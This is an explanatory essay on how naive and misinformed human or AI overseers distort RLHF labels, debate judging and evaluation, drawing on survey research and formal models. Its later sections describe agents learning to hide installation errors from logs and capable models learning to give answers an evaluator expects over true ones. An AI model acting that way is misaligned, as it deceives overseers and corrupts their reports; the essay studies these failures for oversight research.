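# Naive and Misinformed Overseers in AI Evaluation

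## How a naive overseer differs from a misinformed one

An overseer is a person or model that judges whether an AI system's outputs are right, useful or dangerous, and developers use these judgements to train, test or approve the system. Overseers can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. A naive overseer lacks the relevant information and holds no firm belief on the question, while a misinformed overseer confidently holds a false belief about it.

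Suppose a company is training a chatbot to answer health questions and pays two raters, Ruth and Daniel, to compare draft replies to a worried parent. One draft warns that the many vaccinations of early childhood overload the immune system. The other correctly says that they don't. Ruth doesn't know which is right, so she guesses, picks the warning, and enters 50% as her certainty. Daniel read the same warning in a magazine last year, so he picks it immediately, enters 95%, and comments that the other draft could hurt somebody.

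Without the certainty box, the company would have two identical records, each showing that the rater chose the false draft. The difference would appear only with many raters. About half of a hundred people in Ruth's position would choose the false draft, while almost all of a hundred people in Daniel's would.

Real populations include both naive and misinformed people. According to Swissinfo's *Many Swiss don't know the facts about vaccinations*, a University of Lugano survey asked a representative sample of Swiss residents about much the same claim; 23% got it wrong and 33% were "not sure". The article opens by calling most people in Switzerland misinformed, but the mistaken are a majority only if the unsure are counted with them. If the same people were raters and the remaining 44% knew the right answer, the correct draft would win by about 60 to 40 if the unsure guessed at random. If the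 unsure had all read and believed Daniel's magazine, the false draft would win by 56 to 44.

### What overseers do

Much of an overseer's work is producing reward labels, which are ratings of outputs, or preferences between them, that developers use to train a model. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, and developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts which outputs overseers will approve. Developers then train the main model to score well under the reward model, so training reinforces any regularity that the reward model picks up from the labels. Labels from people like Ruth carry almost no signal about vaccines, so the reward model may rely on length or tone instead, while labels from people like Daniel carry a clear but incorrect signal.

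Overseers also act as judges. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not settle the question alone can do so after hearing each side attack the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, which may be wrong. Every judge starts with a prior, the probability they give to an answer before seeing the evidence. Ruth's prior is about one half, so a good argument can persuade her of either answer. Daniel starts at 95% for the false answer, so the honest debater has to weaken that belief before Daniel can accept the true one.

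Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to find a model's failures before they cause harm, works only if the person looking can recognise a failure. Ruth might overlook the vaccine warning, or pass it to someone who knows more. Daniel would approve the warning and log the correct reply as a fault.

The distinction also applies to LLM judges, which are large language models that grade outputs or decide debates in a person's place. An LLM judge is naive about the vaccine question if its probability hovers around 50%, and misinformed if it puts 95% on the falsehood, perhaps because its training text repeated it often.

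### Where the distinction comes from

Political scientists drew this distinction while studying voters. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) objected that their field sorted citizens only into the informed and the uninformed. They called people uninformed if they held no factual belief on a matter, and misinformed if they "firmly hold beliefs that happen to be wrong." The distinction mattered to them partly because of how errors average across a large group. Uninformed people presumably answer at random, so their errors cancel out, but misinformed people may share the same error, which averaging doesn't remove.

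They tested the idea in telephone interviews with 1,160 Illinois residents about welfare policy. One group of about 300 took a multiple-choice quiz on six basic facts and rated their confidence after each answer. Depending on the fact, between two thirds and 90% got it wrong, yet on every item a majority felt very or fairly confident. On five of the six items, people who chose the right answer were less confident than people who chose a wrong one. For example, the true share of American families on welfare was 7%, and 47% of those who chose that figure were confident, compared with 74% of those who chose 25%. The exception was welfare's share of the federal budget, where people with the right answer were slightly more confident. The errors also leaned mostly against welfare.

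Interviewers told a separate group the six facts. Afterwards, that group's policy preferences were no different from those of a control group who had heard nothing. Kuklinski and colleagues then tried a blunter approach with a small sample of students. Each student estimated how much of the budget went to welfare and said how much should; some then learned the real figure, which was usually lower than both. Among those who learned it, the mistaken estimates no longer predicted views on cutting welfare. The analysis included only 66 students, and the researchers themselves called the finding suggestive. Still, it points to a difference between mentioning a fact and directly contrasting it with what someone has just said they believe.

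*The Value of Not Knowing* (Li and Wagner, 2020) tested in two experiments whether naive and misinformed people respond differently to correction. It added a group in between, the ambiguous, who give an answer but admit they are unsure of it. The two researchers described one of the studies in Brookings' *When are readers likely to believe a fact-check?*. About 500 Americans answered questions on 25 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then read a fact-check on one of the claims. It helped people who had said "I don't know" a good deal. It helped the misinformed least, and even right after reading it they were still more likely than not to pick the wrong answer.

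Members of the ambiguous group updated much as the uninformed did, whether or not their guesses had been right. That suggests certainty, more than error itself, made people less willing to update. Li and Wagner also found that the American public was mostly uninformed about the claims, although it is usually described as misinformed. Participants' own answers determined their groups, so confidently wrong people may differ from the unsure in other ways, such as attention or distrust of journalists, and those differences could account for part of the gap in updating.

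*Understanding health knowledge failures* (Schulz and Nakamoto, 2025) applies the distinction to medicine. Researchers usually count wrong answers on a health-knowledge test as failures and then ignore them. The paper uses them to build a measure that distinguishes errors due to uncertainty from errors due to false beliefs. In a representative survey of Swiss adults, uninformed people viewed vaccination more favourably than misinformed people did, were more likely to recommend it, and had received more vaccinations. These differences were distinct from the effect of how much people knew, so two people with equally poor scores can behave quite differently. The survey cannot show that the false beliefs caused the behaviour, since people who dislike vaccines may also collect reasons for disliking them.

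A misinformed judge is usually worse than an ignorant one, though not by definition. Luskin and Sood's *The Waters of Casablanca* (2018) is named after a film character who says he came to a desert city for its healing waters because he was misinformed. Had he known nothing about healing waters, he would have stayed at home and lost little. Luskin and Sood expect ignorance to produce errors in both directions and a popular falsehood to produce errors mostly in one. They also acknowledge that a false belief can lead someone to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. For example, a rater who wrongly thinks a drug is poisonous will correctly mark down an answer that recommends a triple dose of it.

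### Telling the two apart

In practice, researchers ask a person a question with a known answer, then ask how sure the person is. They use both correctness and confidence to judge whether the person is naive or misinformed.

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Knowledge | A lucky or educated guess |
| Wrong answer | Misinformed | Naive, or leaning the wrong way |

Correctness alone is not enough to tell a naive overseer from a misinformed one. Luskin and Sood distinguish four states: knowledge, misinformation, ignorance, and what they call mere belief, an opinion held without much confidence. Knowledge nearly always produces a right answer and misinformation a wrong one. Ignorance and mere belief can each produce a right answer, a wrong answer or a "don't know". A wrong answer might therefore come from misinformation, ignorance or mere belief.

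The format of a question affects how often raters guess and whether their guesses can be told apart from beliefs. Raters guess more when there are fewer options, because the odds of being right look good. Without a "don't know" option, raters who don't know must still give an answer, which then looks like an opinion. A forced choice between two model outputs, the most common kind of reward label, has both problems, so it is close to the worst format for finding out what a rater believes.

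The test also works only for questions that have a correct answer. Luskin and Sood restrict misinformation to claims that are plainly false by the standard of untainted expert opinion, and they admit that any threshold of expert agreement is arbitrary. A rater is not misinformed for preferring a warmer tone or for taking the minority side on a question that still divides specialists.

The harder problem is that people may tell a survey they are "certain" of an answer they made up a few seconds earlier. A Duke University dissertation, *Misinformed?* (2021), argues that earlier work exaggerated how misinformed the public is because its methods could not separate errors people were sure of from wrong guesses. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, went further and tested the people who claimed certainty by asking them again later.

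People who firmly believe something should still believe it a month later. Graham asked people two-option questions, recorded their answers and their certainty on a scale from 50% to 100%, and repeated the questions weeks or months later. The outcome was the probability each person then gave to their original answer. Someone who first chose "true" with 100% certainty and later chose "false" with 70% certainty scores 0.30. Blind guessers should average about 0.5, and firm believers should stay close to 1.

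People who had been completely certain of a correct answer mostly remained so when asked again. In two surveys on science and COVID-19, with 2,999 participants in total, their average certainty was 0.96 on textbook science questions and 0.93 on politically controversial ones. Among people who had been completely certain of a wrong answer on the controversial questions, average certainty fell to 0.77. Wrong answers to some questions were far less stable. When asked again, people who had denied that the planet had warmed over the past century, whatever their initial certainty, on average thought it more likely than not that it had.

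Graham concludes that most such answers are "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from considerations that happen to mislead them. One Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that releasing it would have ended the dispute over his birthplace. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that he had. The first answer alone would not have distinguished this person from a committed believer. Some studies classify people as misinformed if they give a wrong answer with certainty in the top half of the scale, which means 75% or higher on a two-option question. In Graham's data, wrong answers reflected even a modest degree of real belief only when certainty reached about 90%.

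Kuklinski and colleagues asked about confidence only once, on a four-point scale, so an unknown share of their confident overestimators may have been guessing, which weakens the older findings. Graham notes that nobody had yet confirmed the natural prediction that more deeply held false beliefs are harder to correct. Li and Wagner came close, but they compared people who were confidently wrong with people who had no answer, rather than comparing deeply held false beliefs with shallow ones.

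Despite this objection, some false beliefs did persist. People who were certain that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it had not, still gave that answer a probability of 0.86 when asked again. Wrong answers that suited a person's party were also more stable than those that did not, at 0.60 against 0.43 in one survey and 0.62 against 0.42 in another. Even 0.77 is well above the 0.5 of a coin toss. People who reason from the same misleading cue tend to reach the same wrong answer as each other, and to give it again when asked later.

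For anyone collecting reward labels, whether raters share an error matters more than how deeply they believe it. If 200 raters independently infer that the more cautious medical answer must be correct, their labels will contain a shared error even though none of them would defend it for long. Depth matters for correcting the error, because a sentence of explanation may be enough for a shallow belief but not for a deep one. Calling an overseer "misinformed" in the strict sense therefore requires evidence that they were confident in the false belief, ideally from more than one occasion. A wrong label by itself shows only that the overseer made an error.

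A short exercise can improve the measurement of false beliefs. Graham had half of the participants in the science surveys read four short stories about people answering a question on petrol prices and say how certain each character should be. In one story, the character lives in the city, has no car and has no idea of the answer, so the correct response is 50%. The exercise took a typical participant little more than a minute. It raised the correlation between people's false beliefs in the first and second surveys from 0.149 to 0.205, an increase of almost 40%, though the correlation was still low.

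### How false beliefs reach an overseer

An overseer can acquire a false belief in three ways that matter for AI evaluation. The belief may come from earlier model outputs. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) gave early evidence that a language model's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The belief may also come from the media, sometimes without anyone stating it. In Luskin and Sood's example, viewers who see many crime stories and crime dramas come to overestimate the crime rate. Or the belief may come from the model under evaluation, in the answer or argument that the overseer is judging.

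AI researchers have no settled names for the two states. Some who run debate experiments classify judges as "grounded" or "erroneous", theorists build the difference into formal models of belief, and many researchers write only of "weak" or "noisy" supervision, which could mean either.

An overseer can also go from naive to misinformed during an evaluation. Luskin and Sood warn that people filling in a questionnaire pick up hints from earlier questions, draw new inferences, and may keep the results as beliefs. Kuklinski and colleagues argue that people cannot tell a remembered inference from a hard fact, and give it more weight each time they use it. Ruth began her shift with no view on vaccines. If thirty of the drafts she reads that morning repeat the warning in the same confident tone, she may well enter 80% for her certainty by lunchtime. If the company checked her certainty only at the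 start of the day, it would still list her as naive.

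## What mathematical models predict about each failure

Small numerical models show how far apart a naive and a misinformed overseer can end up after seeing the same evidence. The simplest ones cover a single judge, a group of raters who vote, and a reward model trained on the raters' labels. In these models, a naive overseer adds noise and a misinformed one adds bias. However, formal theories of RLHF show that an overseer who only lacks information can also consistently teach a model the wrong behaviour.

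### One judge and a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how a rational judge revises a belief. It is easiest to apply to odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. The judge multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

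odds after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence

Suppose an honest debater presents evidence that favours the truth 4 to 1. A naive judge who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A misinformed judge who starts at odds of 1 to 9 for the truth moves only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the debate ends there, only the naive judge picks the right winner. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves the misinformed judge to 16 to 9, or 64%, and changes the verdict. Daniel, who gave the true answer only 5%, would need three such pieces, which would move him to 17%, 46% and then 77%.

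Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a misinformed judge like Daniel by the same factor as anyone else's, but he starts further from the truth. A judge who starts at odds of 1 to 9 gains 21 percentage points from the first piece and 33 from the second, so an experiment that ends after one piece could make correction look less effective than it is.

Openness also makes a judge easier to mislead. A misleading argument that favours the falsehood 4 to 1 takes Ruth from 50% down to 20%, whereas a judge who began at 9 to 1 for the truth would still give it 69%. The result of a debate therefore depends mostly on which side argues better if the judges are naive, and on whether the honest side can make enough separate points in the time available if they are misinformed. Repeating a point doesn't change the judge's odds, because evidence the judge has already weighed has a strength of 1 to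 1 the next time.

Real people may not give their priors full weight. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who underuse their earlier beliefs when new information arrives. Suppose a judge gives the prior half its proper weight, so that odds of 1 to 9 act like their square root, 1 to 3. One piece of evidence of strength 4 to 1 then moves the judge from 10% to 57%, so a misinformed judge becomes easy to correct. The same judge would also become less sure of a true belief. Odds of 9 to 1 in its favour would shrink to 3 to 1, and a supporting argument of strength 2 to 1 would then leave the judge at 86%, down from 90%. The paper notes that support can weaken a belief in this way. It adds that, on a natural reading of how the neglect works over time, such a person's beliefs follow the most recent signals. In a debate, that would favour whoever speaks last.

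### A judge who misreads the evidence

Daniel may not only start with a false belief but also read new information as support for it, a tendency psychologists call confirmatory bias. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built this bias into a Bayesian model and found that a person can become nearly certain of a falsehood despite receiving an infinite amount of information.

In their model, a person must decide between two hypotheses and initially thinks them equally likely. The person receives a series of independent signals, each more likely to point to the truth than away from it. The person correctly reads signals that support the hypothesis they currently favour, but has a fixed chance of misreading each contradicting signal as support. The person doesn't know about these misreadings and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

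Suppose 60% of signals point to the true answer, and Daniel, who favours the false one, misreads a quarter of the signals that contradict him. Out of 100 signals, about 60 support the true answer, but he counts 15 of those for the false one, so he perceives 45 signals for the true answer and 55 for the false one. He believes that signals are right 60% of the time, so each one multiplies the odds of the answer he thinks it supports by 60/40, or 1.5. The surplus of 10 signals multiplies his odds on the false answer by about 58. Someone who read the same 100 signals correctly would have a surplus of 20 for the true answer, which would multiply its odds by more than 3,000.

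More evidence makes the error worse here because the perceived rate, 45%, is below 50%. With signals that are right 60% of the time, this happens when Daniel misreads more than one in six contrary signals. If the signals were right 90% of the time, he would have to misread more than four in nine. A few pieces of unmistakable evidence should therefore correct a biased judge better than a long series of weak ones.

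The bias can also turn a naive judge into a misinformed one without anyone supplying a falsehood. Ruth starts at even odds, so she has no favourite and reads the first signal correctly. But that signal has a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. If it does, she favours that answer and starts to misread later signals. With the same numbers and an endless series of signals, she ends up certain of the falsehood 17.5% of the time. Someone who starts out 95% confident in the falsehood, as Daniel does, ends up certain of it about 82% of the time.

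A person with this bias tends to be overconfident, because some of the support they remember was really opposition. Sometimes an outsider who knows about the bias should even bet against them. Suppose a judge has leaned towards an answer since the first signal and has counted five signals for it and four against, and so believes it is 60% likely to be right. The outsider knows that this judge would read a later signal as supportive 70% of the time if the answer were right and 55% of the time if it were wrong, so each later signal counted as support is only weak evidence for the answer. The signals counted as opposition keep their full weight, because the judge never misreads support as opposition. The outsider therefore concludes that the other answer is about 56% likely.

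Rabin and Schrag call this "wrongness", and it arises only when the person has seen rather mixed evidence. The biased person's best guess is still right more often than not. They also found that someone who has only recently changed sides is probably underconfident rather than overconfident, because they previously misread evidence for the view they now hold. For a company that reads its raters' comments, a reluctant concession from Daniel is therefore stronger evidence than another confirmation.

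Misreading differs from inattention, though psychologists have often confused the two. A judge who stops listening after forming a view keeps the error but doesn't strengthen it. A later model, in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017), explains how misreading could arise from ordinary ambiguity. People in this model interpret an unclear signal using what they already believe, then update on that interpretation as though it were the evidence itself. Two people who see identical information can then disagree more than before. If this holds for raters, a company that gives Ruth and Daniel the same inconclusive background reading could increase their disagreement.

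### Raters who vote

Companies often collect several labels for the same pair of outputs and use the majority label. If each rater has the same chance of being right and the raters err independently, it is easy to calculate how often the majority is right.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

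This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. With enough raters, a majority vote is reliable if each rater is slightly more likely to be right than wrong (top row), no better than chance if they are all guessing (middle row), and almost always wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong than right (bottom row). Hiring more raters therefore helps only in the first case and makes the results worse in the third.

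A shared false belief breaks the assumption that raters err independently, and this is easy to overlook because the raters need not talk to or copy each other. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a popular myth misleads them. On average they are still right 60% of the time. A majority of five is right on about 84% of the ordinary questions and 6% of the questions affected by the myth, which averages to 68%, the same as in the table, so the company would notice nothing unusual.

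With 101 raters, the difference becomes large. Independent raters with 60% accuracy would reach 98%, but the raters who share the myth reach 80% and can't improve further, because they get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the others wrong.

Agreement among raters doesn't help to find the problem either. Five people guessing at random all choose the false answer about 3% of the time. Five people who each have an 80% chance of believing the myth all choose it about 33% of the time. A company that treated unanimous labels as its most reliable would keep its worst labels. If all five raters relied on the same chatbot for the answer, they would be no more accurate than one rater, whatever the chatbot's accuracy. A simple majority vote can't recover a correct answer that most voters reject, though some other voting rules can.

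### Fitting a reward model to flawed labels

Suppose well-informed raters would prefer the correct vaccine draft 80% of the time, with the other 20% coming from differences of taste. If tired or ignorant raters flip a random 30% of the labels, making mistakes equally often in both directions, the correct draft wins 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). If a false belief instead reverses 70% of the labels on this topic, the correct draft wins 38% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%).

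Developers turn these percentages into scores. They usually assume that the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores, and that equal scores give 50%. The fitted difference is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Labels on the topic | Correct draft wins | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | +1.39 |
| 30% flipped at random | 62% | +0.49 |
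| 70% reversed by a false belief | 38% | −0.49 |

Flipping a share *f* of the labels multiplies the correct draft's lead over 50% by 1 − 2*f*. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the lead from 30 points to 12, flipping 50% removes it, and flipping more puts the false draft ahead. Random flips below one half therefore preserve the order of the two drafts, and the company can compensate by collecting several times as many labels. Above one half, extra labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the correct draft wins about 38% of 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, so the company might still suspect that the drafts are close. With 10,000 labels the margin is one point, and the reward model will favour the false draft with no indication of uncertainty.

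### Work that the overseer only partly sees

In the calculations so far, the outputs stay fixed while overseers make mistakes about them, but RLHF trains the AI to produce whatever scores well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI knows everything about its situation and the overseer sees only part of it. Users of an AI agent often have such a partial view, since they read its report and not the web pages or commands behind it.

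In this model, an overseer sees some observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and scores the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the score as if it described what really happened. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore selects the behaviour with the highest apparent value. The true value affects this choice only as far as the overseer can infer it from the observations.

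The main example is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which adds 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points, and a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user dislikes having errors hidden. If the log shows only the driver installation, either the agent stopped there or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. The overseer's suspicion is the probability they give to the second explanation.

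In one case, an installation succeeds half the time and the overseer's suspicion is 50%. In a second case, the installation succeeds a tenth of the time and the overseer's suspicion is 90%.

| What the agent does | Even chance: true value | Even chance: apparent value | 10% chance: true value | 10% chance: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
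| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the even chance, the best policy (way of behaving) is to try CUDA with normal logging. Training selects hiding instead, because when the agent hides a failure, the overseer thinks there is a half chance that it never tried. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the overseer overestimates that policy more than they would overestimate the truly best one, and also thinks it is better. Here the overseer overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points and doesn't overestimate the honest policy at all. Training stops favoring hiding only once the overseer's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%).

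When installing CUDA has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious overseer would read the resulting log as a probable cover-up and score it at −4.4. Training therefore selects an attempt at CUDA with full logging, even though it will very likely fail, because a visible failure looks better to the overseer than a log with no CUDA output. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true value to make the overseer underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

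Changing the overseer's general level of trust would not solve the problem. If the installation's chance of success is below one third, the best policy is always to stop after the drivers. Standard RLHF does not find that policy at any level of suspicion, and instead produces hidden errors when the overseer is trusting or pointless attempts when suspicion is high. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the situation fully determines the observations, any policy that RLHF prefers but that isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more labels would not help.

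This weakens the simple contrast between naive and misinformed overseers. An overseer who assigns 50% probability to each explanation of a short log is naive about it, yet the agent learns the same wrong lesson every time, because the overseer gives every such log the average score of −2 rather than guessing. A hidden failure is worth −5, so an agent that can produce hidden failures at will gains from the difference.

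The overseer's belief also goes out of date. Half of the short logs may have come from hidden failures when training began, which would have made the overseer's 50% estimate correct. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, all short logs come from hidden failures, and the same estimate is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues show that the distortion would vanish if the overseer always knew the agent's current policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they regard that as unrealistic.

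The evidence for these claims is mathematical, supported by small simulations. Lang and colleagues trained agents in these toy environments on feedback from a simulated human, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. They did not test people. They consider it optimistic to assume that human choices are as predictable as their simulated human's, so they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

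### Recovering values from mistaken feedback

If wrong labels come from wrong beliefs, a developer who knew the beliefs could reinterpret the labels. Daniel, for example, rejects the correct vaccine draft because he thinks it will harm children. A system trained to take his label literally learns to penalise the draft. If it were also given his beliefs, it would learn that he wants to protect children, and could then work out that the correct draft would do so.

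Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the simulated human's beliefs in their software environments. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action every time in four settings, and the informed version found the best action in three of them. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the theory did not determine the answer in that setting.

Different sets of values could still produce the same feedback, and Lang and colleagues call this the ambiguity. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the overseer's scores determine only the average value of those two successes. If the overseer thinks they are equally likely, an average of 10 could mean that both are worth 10, or that success is worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. An algorithm that settled on 0 and 20 would train the agent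 to switch off error messages every time, even with a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in that model leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

The method requires a probability for every possible sequence of events behind a log, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those sequences with features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. In an early experiment that the paper uses as an example, an AI controlled a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the AI. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have attributed the reward to grasping.

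Their model assumes that a person's true values are a weighted sum over features, and that feedback uses the same weights with the amounts that the person believes are present:

true score = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value)

feedback = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value)

This framework applies to misinformed overseers as well as those with an obstructed view, because it allows for an overseer who sees everything and still misunderstands it.

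In one example, an overseer scores four pieces of code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the overseer misses. The overseer believes none of the code has a vulnerability, so the scores don't show how much they would mind one. A reward function that treats vulnerabilities as desirable therefore fits the feedback as well as the true reward function does.

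Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the overseer does notice. Suppose the overseer gives it −6 points and gives 4 points to the otherwise identical piece with the missed vulnerability. The difference shows that a vulnerability is worth −10 points. A developer who knows which piece the overseer misread can correct its score from 4 to −6. The developer then has the right values, even though the overseer is still mistaken about that code.

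Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears. This happens if one can reconstruct the actual features of every possible output by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the overseer believes they have seen. The reconstruction requires the overseer to recognise every kind of harm at least some of the time. On this account, one can correct for harms that the overseer sometimes misses, but not for harms they never notice, because those don't show up in the feedback.

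Developers will rarely know an overseer's exact beliefs, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know them with "belief model covering". One model covers another if it can express every combination of true scores and feedback that the other can. A developer could then use a broad model that is sure to include the overseer's real one, without knowing which part of it is correct. If the broad model is also complete, any values that fit the feedback under that model give the right scores. However, a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more.

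The paper illustrates the drawback with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer wants the hand to press the button, doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, and sees it only from below. A developer could use a model that distinguishes every position, as long as it requires mirror-image positions to have equal value. That model covers the overseer's model and leaves no ambiguity. Without the requirement, a reward of +1 for pressing in one position and −1 in its mirror image would cancel out in everything the overseer sees, so feedback could never rule it out.

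For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features, since other research has found that many human concepts appear there in a simple form. It is harder to find a second model that misses whatever the overseer misses. They propose prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Where the overseer lacks information, the reward model could be given only what the overseer saw while it learns from the labels, and the full record afterwards. They describe the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it. There is no particular reason to expect that any blind spots in an earlier version of a model would include Daniel's belief about vaccines.

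### Training a model to predict its evaluator

A capable AI may learn to exploit an evaluator's mistakes even when it knows the right answer. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem and proves limits on what feedback can achieve.

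In this model, an answer is honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. In training, an evaluator makes a best guess about the truth, and the AI earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The AI could earn the reward by answering honestly, or by becoming an "evaluation simulator", which works out what the evaluator will think and gives that answer.

Whether the AI becomes dishonest depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the AI can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable AI will be dishonest. Such an AI has an accurate picture of the world, including the evaluator, so it knows both the right answer and that a different answer would get a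 higher reward.

On a question with two possible answers, the flip rates from the reward-fitting example determine which answer gets the higher average reward. If the evaluator errs at random 30% of the time, the true answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and the false one 0.3, so the AI does better by answering honestly. If a false belief reverses 70% of the evaluator's verdicts on the topic, the averages swap. If the evaluator tosses a coin, both answers average 0.5 and the AI has no reason to prefer either.

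A naive evaluator who reasons sensibly can still make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict. For example, a code reviewer may know that 95% of tidy-looking code works and approve all of it because the other 5% looks the same. Approval is the best guess given what the reviewer can see. An AI that can spot the hidden bugs can also predict the approval, so it learns to call the buggy code correct. The reward formula in Friedl and colleagues' paper gives the evaluator an accurate model of the world, so any errors come from missing information. A misinformed evaluator, whose model of the world is false, would make further predictable errors. Friedl and colleagues call their assumption of an accurate model overly optimistic and leave misinformed evaluators to later work.

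Their other main result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some situation outside it. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator behave identically until that situation arises, so a training method that does not favor one equally capable AI over another may produce either. Removing every misinformed rater from a dataset would therefore not guarantee an honest model on questions that are too hard for the remaining raters.

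This second theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and nobody has shown which of these two they favour. The proofs also assume that the developers and the AI have the same concepts, and the theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the AI's answers affect only its reward. The results cover only training that depends on the AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues hope for methods that also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

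### When noise stops cancelling out

The rule that a naive overseer adds harmless noise and a misinformed one adds lasting bias depends on assumptions that may not hold in ordinary labelling work. One is that unsure people are equally likely to guess either way. If they are, raters like the people in the Swiss vaccine survey would favour the correct draft overall, because more of them are informed than mistaken. A false belief held by only a minority then acts much like noise, shrinking the correct draft's lead without reversing it. But if about 82% of the unsure raters choose the false draft, perhaps because it sounds more cautious, the lead disappears. Graham's finding that many wrong answers come from a misleading cue suggests that such one-sided guessing is common.

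Another assumption is that noise affects everything equally, which can fail because naive raters may be unable to judge a fact but still see clearly which answer is longer or more polite. Suppose the reward model learns to add 0.8 to the score of the longer answer. With clean labels, the correct answer's advantage of 1.39 outweighs that, so a short correct answer beats a long false one. If 30% of the factual judgments are flipped at random, the advantage falls to 0.49 and the model learns to give the long false answer, even though a correct answer still scores higher than a false one of the same length.

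Whether rater errors look random also depends on what information is available. With an overall error rate of 30%, raters might mislabel 30% of items on every topic, or 10% on three quarters of the topics and 90% on the rest. A company that reports only the overall rate can't distinguish these cases. But the model in training receives the topic of every question, so in the second case it will learn to be right on most topics and wrong on the others. To find out which case applies, the company has to check labels against known answers separately for each topic, including topics where its raters all agree.

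## Psychology experiments on anchoring, lasting beliefs and errors learned from AI

A judge who followed Bayes' rule would return to their earlier belief after learning that a piece of evidence was worthless. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people only partly return to their earlier belief. In newer experiments, the bad evidence comes from an AI system, and people keep making its mistakes after the experimenters switch it off.

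### Anchoring on a first value

Anchoring occurs when the first value or answer people see pulls their later judgements towards it. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a demonstration that Wilson and colleagues call a classic. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. Participants then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

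Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the value in front of them, adjust it in the right direction, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards. A rater who forms an impression of a long answer from its opening lines could make the same kind of mistake.

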